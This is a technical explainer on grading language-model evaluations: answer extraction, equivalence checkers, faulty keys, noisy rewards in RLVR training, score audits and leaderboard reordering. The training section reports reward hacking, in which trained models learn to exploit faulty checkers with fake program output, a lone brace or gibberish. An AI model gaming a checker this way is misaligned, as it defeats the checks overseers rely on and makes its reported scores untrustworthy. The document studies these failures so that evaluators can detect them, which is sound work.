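| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.2% | 91.2% | 98.8% |

With the old parser, GPT-5 seemed to be 11 points worse than DeepSeek V3 at maths in French. With the new one, the difference was about one point. DeepSeek V3's score didn't change, presumably because it wrote its numbers in a form that the old parser could read.

In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the old parser did not convert, so correct answers could not match the key. The new parser alone raised the model's Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

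Peter and colleagues warn against reusing their parser without changes. It works for MGSM because every answer is a whole number, but it would turn "18 apples after 3 days" into 3. No parser can determine whether "1.500" means 1,500 or one and a half unless the writer's convention is known. It is safer to ask the model for a last line with ordinary digits and no thousands separator, and to set the parser to the expected language in case the model doesn't follow that format.

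### When the reasoning and the declared answer conflict

All the errors so far come from misreading the model's declared answer. But when that answer contradicts the reasoning, an extractor can read every word correctly and still need a rule for what to return. In one response that Molfese and colleagues print, the explanation places most Venus figurines (small prehistoric statues) in Europe, which was option A, but the response ends with "Answer: B. Africa".

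The MMLU-Adversarial test set is built from such cases. For the first half, Gemini 1.5 Flash took 1,000 real responses and changed only the declared answer, so that it no longer matched the reasoning. For the second half, it wrote 1,000 responses that argue for several options and call each one correct. People checked all the responses. The expected output is always "[No valid answer]".

| Extractor | Conflicting reasoning and answer flagged | Several answers flagged |
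|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The first column is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Under Yu and colleagues' definition, if a derivation is followed by a single statement of the answer, xFinder should extract that statement. Returning B for the figurines would therefore follow xFinder's own rule, although Molfese and colleagues wanted a different one. However, the flagging rates don't show whether xFinder returned B or the intended A in such cases, and the two answers would receive opposite marks. The second column is clearer evidence of failure, because xFinder's own definition also calls for "[No valid answer]" when a response commits to several answers.

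Extraction models may also answer the question themselves. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder texts that listed all the options and stated that one was correct and easy to identify, without naming it. With one such text, the 8-billion-parameter xFinder model returned a letter 58.9% of the time on MMLU, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, compared with about 25% for guessing. In a real evaluation, the tested model would receive marks for questions that the extractor had solved. When a text presented the whole list as the correct option, the smaller xFinder model returned a letter 96.9% of the time, but only 23.1% of its letters were correct, so it was probably guessing.

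#### Which answer to return

One rule is to return the declared answer, whatever the reasoning supports. A user would act on that answer, and anyone can check the extraction by looking at the end of the response. The rule also treats both kinds of contradiction alike, giving no credit for a wrong answer after a correct derivation and credit for a right answer after a faulty one. However, it scores a slip in the last line the same as not knowing the material. The figurine response would score zero on an archaeology test even though its reasoning supports the right answer.

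Inferring the intended answer avoids that, which makes it attractive when the test is supposed to measure knowledge. But the extractor then has to determine which of two statements is the intended answer, and a capable extractor may do so by working out which is correct. Choosing the correct statement in all 11 conflicting responses among the 250 with reasoning could have added up to 4.4 points to the score. Inference is easier to defend when the response states no final answer, because there is none to override. Molfese and colleagues allowed their readers to infer an answer from coherent reasoning in that case.

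A third possibility is to flag the conflict. In that study, only 23 in 1,000 responses contained conflicts, few enough for a person to read them all. But a flagged response still needs a mark. Counting it as wrong penalises a model whose declared answer was right, while leaving it out of the total helps a model that contradicts itself mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Flagging also requires a way to detect conflicts, and xFinder detected hardly any.

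For a test of final answers, the best default is to grade the declared answer and use a second check, which cannot change the extracted answer, to record any conflict with the rest of the response. The evaluator can then report the score and how much it would change under another rule. When a response corrects itself, the later answer replaces the earlier one, so the correction does not count as a conflict.

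Sometimes the letter and text of the declared answer don't match, as in "The capital of France is A. Paris" when Paris is option C. The extractor then has no single answer to return, so it needs the evaluator's rule on whether the letter or the text counts. Molfese and colleagues' readers found only two such cases in 1,000 responses, but a model that is bad at matching options to letters could produce many more.

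### Testing an extractor

Before the main run, an evaluator can test an extractor on short invented responses whose correct extraction is known. In the cases below, the options are A) 20%, B) 28%, C) 36%, D) 40% and E) 42% unless otherwise stated, and the extractor should return the declared answer.

| Response | Expected result | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is D. No, I forgot the discount. The answer is B." | B | Taking the first match |
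| "The answer is B. Many people would think the answer is D." | B | Taking the last match |
| "Final answer: B) 28%" | B | Failing on extra text |
| "The sale price is 28% above the cost." | B | Failing when the answer has no letter |
| "I cannot tell which option is right." (ten options, A to J) | No answer | Reading the pronoun as an option |
| "Option A is too low. Option B" (cut off) | No answer | Guessing from an unfinished response |
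| "Final answer: X, where X is the letter of the correct choice" | No answer | Reading a copied instruction as an answer |
| "One of the five options is correct, and it is easy to see which." | No answer | Solving the question |
| "It is either B or D." | No answer | Choosing between several answers |
| "This gives 28%. Answer: C" | C, with a flag | Replacing the declared answer |
| "Réponse : 2.000" (French, number required) | 2000 | Misreading the thousands separator |
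| "উত্তর: ১৮" (Bengali, number required) | 18 | Failing to convert numerals |

Models will also produce phrasings that nobody thought to invent, so the evaluator needs to test the extractor on real responses. Two people should extract the answers from a sample for each model and prompt, following the same written rules and without seeing the answer key. The sample should include responses that reached a fallback rule and responses where the extractor returned nothing. The evaluator should then compare their answers with the extractor's, not just the resulting marks, and report the results for each model, because an average can hide one model whose answers the extractor constantly gets wrong. Even if the extractor makes no errors on 100 responses, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

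Running a second, different extractor on all the responses takes little extra work and helps find extraction errors. If pattern matching and an extraction model return different answers, a person should read the response. Agreement is some evidence that the extracted answer is correct, but both methods may make the same mistake.

The evaluator should settle the extraction rules before seeing any scores and save the full responses, so that a later correction doesn't require running the models again. If a rule has to change, the evaluator should apply the new version to every model, including those whose scores looked right. The rules should also be tested again for each new model, prompt or language, because patterns that extract one model's answers perfectly may miss most of another's.

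## Comparing the extracted answer with the key

Even when the extractor returns the model's final answer exactly, that answer may be written differently from the key. The program that checks equivalence, often called a checker or verifier, must treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal without accepting answers that are merely close.

### Three kinds of checker

*String matching* compares characters. Most string checkers first tidy both texts, for example by removing spaces and units, and then require an exact match. This is fast and predictable, but it only allows for variations the programmer thought of.

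*Symbolic comparison* treats both texts as mathematics. The software converts each into an expression, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero, as it does for 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2. Many checkers also compare numerical values and allow a small difference for rounding. The software can't compare the texts unless it can convert both.

*Model-based checking* uses a language model to compare the extracted answer with the key. The model is usually given the question too, as in the answer matching that Chandak and colleagues recommend.

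| The question asks for | Key | Answer | Correct verdict | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probability | 1/2 | 0.5 | Accept | String matching rejects it |
| An acute angle | π/4 | 45° | Accept | String and symbolic checkers reject it |
| A duration | 3 hours | 180 minutes | Accept | A checker that drops units compares 3 with 180 |
| The solution of an inequality | (2, 5) | 2 < x < 5 | Accept | A symbolic checker reads (2, 5) as a point |
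| Both roots of an equation | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | Accept | String matching rejects the new order |
| A point | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | Reject | A checker that ignores order accepts it |
| 12/36 in lowest terms | 1/3 | 12/36 | Reject | Symbolic comparison accepts it |
| An exact count | 10,000 | 10,001 | Reject | A checker with a rounding allowance accepts it |
| Anything | Any | { | Reject | Some model-based checkers accept it |

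In several of these rows, the correct verdict can't be determined without the question. String and symbolic checkers normally receive only the two answers, so the evaluator has to build the relevant information from the question into the checker's rules or the required answer format.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on real responses to problems from four maths datasets. GPT-4o judged which responses really matched the key, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

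They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On mathematics, precision was at least 0.99 in every case. The table shows recall for responses from a 32B reasoning model. The last column covers a separate set of general science questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Maths average | Science |
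|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math, symbolic | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify, symbolic | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

A model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly would score about 74 if the checker's recall were 0.93, and 69 if it were 0.86. Recall was lower for the stronger models in the study because they solved harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to write. A checker can therefore make the gap between a strong and a weak model look smaller than it is.

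In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7B reasoning model answer about 250,000 maths problems four times each and collected 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models reviewed these answers and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models on only one.

This figure of more than 38% is a share of the responses the checker rejected, although the paper's summary describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The checker accepted at most 774,000 of about a million responses. If nearly all of those were correct, it wrongly rejected at least 10% of the correct answers, which is similar to the error rates in the table above.

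The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the answer. Formatting came second, and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other, came third.

#### The same checker with different settings

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 answer keys to find out which forms of an answer verifiers wrongly reject. The rewrites, such as adding a space or a full stop, cannot change a key's meaning, so every rejection is an error and nobody has to label the verdicts. The first column of figures below gives Xin's headline result, and the second comes from combining the published counts.

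| Checker | Accepted, of the forms it claims to handle | Accepted, of all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | 95.2% | 87% |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

Models usually write formulas in LaTeX. The first column makes string matching look better than it is, because that checker isn't meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected all of them. The second checker never gave a wrong verdict on a rewrite, but it crashed or otherwise failed to return a verdict on the remaining 12.7%, which most scoring software would record as wrong answers.

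Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. It accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. An evaluator can prevent many of these errors by trimming the extracted answer before comparing it with the key.

These percentages are not error rates for an ordinary evaluation, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others. Math-Verify did much better on the real maths responses that Huang and colleagues collected. But the audit shows that a checker's name is not enough to reproduce a score, because the two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

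Xin also looked for wrong answers that the checkers accept. The second checker allows a relative difference of 0.0001, or 1 part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 such answers when the key was 10,000 or more.

#### Adding a model

A language model can recognise many of the equivalences that rules miss. One 7B model in the study by Huang and colleagues converted 45° to π/4 and accepted the answer. But models also accept more wrong answers than rules do, so the team used them only to recheck answers the rules had rejected. On Skywork-OR1, using a small model trained for checking this way raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell from 0.99 to 0.98.

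Unlike in the combination that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested, the model here also reviews answers that the software found but failed to match.

Some model-based checkers accept answers with no content. Huang and colleagues submitted gibberish, symbols such as "{" and statements that merely asserted correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44% of the empty symbols and 78% of one kind of fake explanation. Larger models generally accepted fewer fake answers, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 19% of the same symbols and 38% of the same explanations. Two xVerify models, which return a verdict without writing any reasoning, were the most robust, accepting about 1% or less of the main kinds of fake answer.

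### When the key is wrong

A wrong key denies credit to correct answers and gives credit to wrong answers that match it. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which researchers found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about writing database queries. When the same researchers built a set of wrong answers from a model's supposed mistakes, 16.4% turned out to be correct, because the keys were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The survey also reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were wrong.

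These rates come from different kinds of data and don't give a typical figure for a maths benchmark. To look for errors in a particular key, an evaluator can list the questions on which several strong models give the same answer but the key has a different one, and have someone solve those questions without seeing either answer. This won't find errors where the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

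### When the check is also the training reward

Developers use the same checkers to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several responses to a question, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A checking error therefore affects what the model learns as well as its score.

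Let $\rho^+$ be the false positive rate, here the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $c$. Its average reward is then

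$$c(1-\rho^-) + (1-c)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Jc$$

A correct answer scores $J(1-c)$ above this average, and a wrong one scores $Jc$ below it. With a perfect checker, these gaps would be $1-c$ and $c$, so checking errors multiply the learning signal by $J$.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates from a study by Cai and colleagues for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so $J = 1 - 0 - 0.104 = 0.896$. A model-based checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so $J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 = 0.502$. Given 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the rule-based checker would reward about 45 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the model-based checker would reward about 42 correct answers and 17 wrong ones.

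GRPO, a common training method, also divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between correct and wrong answers then becomes

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \rho^+ + Jc$$

The table applies this formula to the two checkers and gives the gap as a percentage of what a perfect checker would produce.

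| | Rule-based checker | Model-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Signal when the model is right half the time | 90% | 51% |
| Signal when the model is right 10% of the time | 94% | 31% |

On hard questions most answers are wrong, so a checker that accepts a third of the wrong ones rewards far more wrong answers than right ones. This may help explain why false positives can do more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment by Rad and colleagues with $J = 0.3$, a model scored 14.6 when most of the checker's errors were false positives, 16.0 when most were false negatives, and 20.8 with clean rewards.

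#### Does a noisy checker only slow learning down?

Rad and colleagues predict that a model improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if $J$ is zero, and gets worse if $J$ is negative. In their theory, a low positive value only slows the improvement. When they trained a small model on programming tasks with artificial errors, its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

But in practice, extra training doesn't always make up for the errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added artificial errors while training two small Qwen models on GSM8K, and the loss of accuracy persisted even when the models wrote many more responses per question. The theory also assumes that nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, but many training set-ups do so deliberately. Models also differ in how well they tolerate errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B coped well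 with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

Natural false negatives also harm training. When a checker rejects every response to a question, all the rewards are equal and the model being trained learns nothing from that question. Early in a training run by Xu and colleagues, the rule-based checker rejected every response to 50% of the questions, while their reviewing models did so for only 35%. Adding a second check by a model improved the final results by 2.3 points in Huang and colleagues' main experiment and by about the same amount in Xu and colleagues' work.

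### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random grading error is equally likely whatever the model writes, so the model can't learn to cause it. Other errors depend on a feature of the response, such as a word or a format. If a wrong answer with that feature earns a reward, training makes the feature more common, and the false positive rate rises.

An otherwise accurate checker might accept any response containing the word "python". If the model never uses the word, the checker makes no errors and $J$ is 1. If the model learns during training to use it every time, every response earns a reward and $J$ falls to 0. Measuring $J$ only before training would not reveal the problem.

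Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a perfect checker. When the magic word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly normal working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

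Accepting near misses also did harm. When the checker allowed a small relative error, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. The rounding allowance in Xin's audit is the same type of error, but it affects only wrong answers that are very close to a large correct answer.

False negatives that depended on features of the response were less harmful because the model could learn to avoid them. It stopped using a formatting mark that the checker rejected and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

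The researchers planted these faults, but a similar collapse happened with a real checker. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to check answers, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed test. They then used it as a second check when training another model. After about 450 steps, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same answers fell, because the model being trained had learned to submit a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. The original version of the checker was less accurate on the fixed test but caused no such collapse.

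Not every repeatable false positive leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on a set of programming tasks with their original tests and with stricter ones. The original tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward but had little effect on accuracy on new tasks. Each fault accepted particular wrong programs for a particular task, so no single trick worked across tasks.

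Developers can estimate a checker's error rates on a small labelled sample and use them to correct the training signal, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) does. The method assumes one fixed pair of rates, so it suits random errors better than errors that grow as the model learns to exploit them.

### Do derivations and answers drift apart in training?

A checker that scores only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a faulty one that happens to end correctly. If a response's derivation is sound but its final answer contradicts it, training makes the sound steps less likely along with the wrong answer. So it is plausible that answer-only rewards weaken the connection between a model's derivations and its answers.

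Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest before-and-after comparison in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They further trained a 7B model that reasons about images and video, rewarding correct answers and the required format. An AI judge found that the share of responses whose answer agreed with the reasoning fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on visual maths problems and from 82.3% to 79.7% on questions about videos. Human experts also found declines, of three and two responses respectively, but they checked only 50 responses per benchmark.

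*CORA* followed four small Qwen models through training on visual tasks and had GPT-5 label about 719,000 responses. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often increased. The count of inconsistent responses includes those whose reasoning reached no conclusion, so it can rise because a model has stopped writing useful reasoning, even if the model doesn't contradict itself more often.

The two studies differ on whether the reasoning or the answer is wrong more often. In CORA's inconsistent responses, the declared answer was correct more often than the answer the reasoning implied, as one would expect if training improves the answers and neglects the reasoning. But Huang and colleagues found that 18.4% of responses from another trained model, Video-R1-7B, had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and only 2.5% had the reverse. Answer-only training should discourage wrong answers after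 correct reasoning, so something else probably contributed, such as trouble matching options to letters.

*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) reports inconsistency of about 25% on two driving-related visual tasks, trajectory prediction and object detection, but this figure measures something different. The paper had a model write several answers after each piece of reasoning and counted a case as inconsistent when either the reasoning or the answer was rated above average and the other below. An unlucky answer after good reasoning meets that definition even if it doesn't contradict the reasoning.

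#### Rewarding consistency

Several teams have added a second reward for answers that fit the reasoning.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-CARE* that after answer-only training on video questions, the reasoning matched the answer in only 57.9% of responses. In their method, a slowly updated copy of the model reads the reasoning and estimates how likely the correct answer is to follow. Correct responses get a bonus if this likelihood is high compared with other responses to the same question. Consistency rose by 24.5% (apparently percentage points), and accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. The method also removed a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but comparisons with other versions suggest that the bonus itself contributed to the gains.

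The method by Huang and colleagues shuffles the answer options, shows the model its own reasoning again and asks for a second answer. The model gets the highest reward only if both answers are correct and have the same content. Compared with answer-only training, this raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on maths. It also raised consistency to 87.5% on the visual maths problems. Part of the benefit may come from discouraging reasoning that ends in a bare letter, since "the answer is C" points to the wrong option after the shuffle.

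CORA trains a small classifier to estimate whether the answer follows from the reasoning and uses that estimate as the reward. Inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose in 15. The 7B models benefited more reliably than the smaller ones.

| Model | Benchmark | Inconsistency, answer-only reward | Inconsistency, with consistency reward | Change in accuracy |
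|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AlgoPuzzleVQA | 12.5% | 2.5% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | PuzzleVQA | 30.2% | 5.0% | +5.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MathVista | 10.1% | 15.1% | +1.9 points |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MathVision | 47.0% | 54.8% | −3.7 points |

The same remedy can apply to AI judges. While training a model to assess actions on a computer screen, *OS-Oracle* (2025) found critiques that supported an action but were followed by a verdict that the action was wrong. It added a reward for agreement between the critique and the verdict.

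A model can also exploit a consistency reward by distorting its reasoning to fit a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues limit that risk by giving the bonus only to correct responses. Even then, a model could earn it with reasoning that does little more than state the answer.

All these experiments used models that work with images or video, and most of the models were small. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning in text-only models keeps pace better with their answers during training. The measured declines in consistency are only a few points. Answer-only training may therefore contribute to text models giving answers that contradict their reasoning, but this has not been established.

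### Choosing and testing a checker

For letters and whole numbers, string matching is usually enough after cleaning up the text. Formulas need symbolic comparison. The evaluator should set the rounding allowance for each type of question, with none for exact counts. Answers with words, units or several acceptable forms need to be checked by a model that is also given the question. For a mix of question types, a sensible default is to apply rule-based checks first and send the answers they reject to a model.

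A prompt that specifies the form of the answer can make comparison easier. For example, "Give the angle in radians as an exact fraction of π" leaves fewer correct forms than "Find the angle". If the form is part of the task, as when a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, the evaluator should test for it separately.

An evaluator can first compare each key with itself to find keys that the software cannot read. The evaluator can then test equivalent rewrites like Xin's and wrong answers close to the key, including some with large numbers. The evaluator should count crashes and timeouts separately. For a model-based checker, the test should include empty answers, single symbols and claims such as "this answer is correct".

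A checker's measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a model-based checker, gpt-oss-20b, on 114 constructed cases. The checker judged 113 of them correctly (99.1%), and its one error was accepting an empty answer. But 90 of the cases were exact copies of the key, clearly different answers or empty ones, so the result is weak evidence that the checker can handle difficult notation.

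A person should then check real answers from every model, as with an extractor, but using separate samples of answers the checker accepted and answers it rejected. Evaluators should report the checker, its version and its settings with the results, since any of them can change the marks.

Developers who use the checker for training need to repeat these tests as the model changes. They can regularly have a person or a more reliable checker mark a sample of new responses. If the training reward keeps rising while those marks stay flat or fall, the model has probably learned to exploit an error in the checker, and the developers should stop and read its responses.

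## Auditing a score and deciding whether to grade the reasoning

Testing an extractor or a checker shows how often it fails on the test cases, but not how many marks in a finished evaluation are wrong, because errors at different steps can add up or cancel out. Someone has to read a sample of the marked responses to estimate that number.

### Reading a sample of marks

The evaluator should draw one random sample from the items marked wrong and another from those marked right. If the evaluator checks only the items marked wrong, the audit can raise the score but not lower it, because every grading error found there adds a point.

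1. Draw both samples for each model, and keep the prompt, the full response, the extracted answer, the key and the mark together.
2. Check the question and the key before looking at the response. This takes someone who knows the subject.
3. Find the declared answer and compare it with the key by hand. If the mark is wrong, work out which step caused the error.
4. If the declared answer really is wrong, read the derivation to see whether it supports that answer.
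5. Have a second person label part of the sample independently, and report how often the two agree.

| What the reader finds | Stage | What happens to the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The run crashed, or the grader never ran | Running the test | Rerun or grade the item |
| The response hit the length limit before giving an answer | Truncation | Rerun with a higher limit |
| The software picked out the wrong text, or none | Extraction | Correct it |
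| The answer is right but in another form | Equivalence check | Correct it |
| The key is wrong, or the question has several defensible answers | Answer key | Fix the item or drop it for every model |
| The derivation reaches the right result, but the declared answer differs | Model (contradicting answer) | Leave it wrong and count it separately |
| The steps are sound but answer a different question | Model | Leave it wrong |
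| The derivation is wrong | Model | Leave it wrong |

The case in the second-to-last row is easy to confuse with a contradicting answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added up their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. The declared answer follows from the derivation but answers a different question from the one asked.

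In that study, a large audit of this kind, physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and attributed 194 to flawed questions or keys, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. In one grader error, the software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

These proportions are not typical of wrong marks in general, because on four of the benchmarks the physicists read only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. A strong model is especially likely to be marked wrong every time when the answer key is wrong, so this selection favours flawed questions. It also leaves out false positives.

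Software can help select which marks to read, but it shouldn't be used to count the wrong ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a 200-question audit in which strict text rules flagged 19 marks as suspicious, and human reviewers found that 18 of them were fine.

### A worked correction

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 items and the software marks 700 of the answers right. The evaluator reads 100 of the 300 answers marked wrong and 100 of the 700 marked right.

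| | Marked wrong | Marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 300 | 700 |
| Items read | 100 | 100 |
| Grading errors found | 12 | 2 |
| Estimated grading errors in total | 36 | 14 |
| 95% range for that total | 21 to 59 | 4 to 49 |

If $R$ items are marked right and $W$ wrong, and the error rates in the two samples are $e_R$ and $e_W$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{R(1-e_R) + W e_W}{R+W} = \frac{700 \times 0.98 + 300 \times 0.12}{1000} = 72.2\%$$

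The model regains about 36 items and loses about 14.

The evaluator also finds that five of the 100 answers marked wrong contradict their own reasoning, which suggests about 15 such answers in total. They stay marked wrong unless the evaluation scores derivations.

The ranges in the table come from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for a share $p$ found in a sample of $n$:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

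For 12 in 100, this gives about 7% to 20%. For 2 in 100, it gives about 0.6% to 7%, a wide range when applied to 700 items. Together, these ranges put the corrected score between roughly 68% and 75%. That includes the original 70%, so this audit doesn't establish that the software's score was too low.

The audit is still useful because it shows what to repair. If seven of the 12 errors came from one extraction rule, the evaluator can fix that rule, mark all 1,000 responses again, and count the errors it caused instead of estimating them.

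#### Using error rates measured elsewhere

Sometimes an evaluator already knows a grader's error rates from another set of labelled responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction for that case. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of items marked right, $q_1$ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The estimated true accuracy is

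$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the worked example, the grader accepts about 686 of 722 correct answers and rejects about 264 of 278 wrong ones, so both rates are 95%. The formula gives (0.70 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 72.2% again.

The denominator is $J$, the quantity that determines the strength of the training signal. When $J$ is small, slight errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the corrected score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a grader can have a small $J$ and still look accurate. For example, if 90% of the answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time, but its $J$ is zero. The correction also fails if the grader makes more errors on the new model's responses than on the responses used to measure its error rates.

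### How grading errors reorder models

A grader with the same error rates for every model narrows the gaps between their scores but doesn't change their expected order. If it correctly marks 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86% on average, and one with a true accuracy of 30% scores 32%. Chance can still reverse the order of two models.

Models' ranking can change when grading errors affect some models more than others. Suppose model A answers 75% of questions correctly and model B 72%. If the grader rejects 10% of A's correct answers, because A tends to write out units, and only 2% of B's, the recorded scores are 67.5% for A and 70.6% for B.

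Averaging several runs of an AI judge reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't remove errors that always go the same way. Exact text matching made such errors in a test in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), rejecting 48 of 115 correct answers and accepting none of 26 wrong ones.

#### Rankings that changed

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that some conversations on HAL, a public ranking of AI agents, were recorded as failures without being graded. In one test, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer, and the grader runs only when the conversation formally ends. Generalist, a general-purpose agent program, often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. As a result, the grader scored only 51% of its conversations, and the rest were recorded as failures. The grader scored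 98% of the conversations for Tool-Calling, a program written for this benchmark.

On the tasks that involved the booking database, Generalist scored 30%, 13 points behind Tool-Calling. When Liu graded the missing conversations, Generalist rose to 43% and the gap closed. Across individual runs, 48 of 351 pairwise orderings reversed.

Much of that gain came from tasks that only required looking something up. The benchmark passes an agent on these tasks whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did little could pass. On tasks that required a change to the database, Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%. The original comparison was unfair, but the tie doesn't show that the two programs are equally good at changing bookings.

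Corrections to keys and graders can also change the order. On PHYBench, one of the benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first:

| Model | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

The grading caused most of the original 20-point spread. The new order means little, because only 87 questions remained and less than three points separate the models. The leader also changed on one other benchmark, but the three models stayed in the same order on the remaining four.

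How failed runs are scored can affect results as much as any grading error. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which tests models on building financial spreadsheets, 141 of 1,152 runs failed or could not be scored. Counting those runs as zero instead of leaving them out moved Doubao 2.1-pro from 8th place to 22nd. Both rankings can be useful. The ranking without those runs describes the quality of finished work, while the ranking that counts them as zero also reflects how likely a model is to finish.

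#### Rankings that held

Other studies found that grading errors barely changed rankings. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, simulated its grader's errors 500 times. The top two models never changed places, and only the closely scored models in positions three to five did. But the simulation treated errors as independent and applied the same rates to every model, so it couldn't show the effect of a grader that misreads one model in particular. *KnowVis* (2026) corrected a judge's actual mistakes on images from five models, and no model moved more than one place, though the check covered only 50 images.

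Whether an error matters for the ranking also depends on how close the models' scores are. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that 12 had a leading tier of several models that the test couldn't reliably separate. Correcting a few marks within such a tier can put a different model first without showing that it is better.

### What to report

A single accuracy figure combines wrong answers with several kinds of failure. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (Powers, Seum and Slhoub, 2026) separates them in a comparison of three small models on maths questions. It labels each response as correct, a wrong answer (the software extracted an answer that didn't match), an extraction failure (the model wrote something, but the software found no usable answer) or a hard failure (the run timed out, crashed or returned nothing). Failures still count against accuracy, but readers can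 see how many there were.

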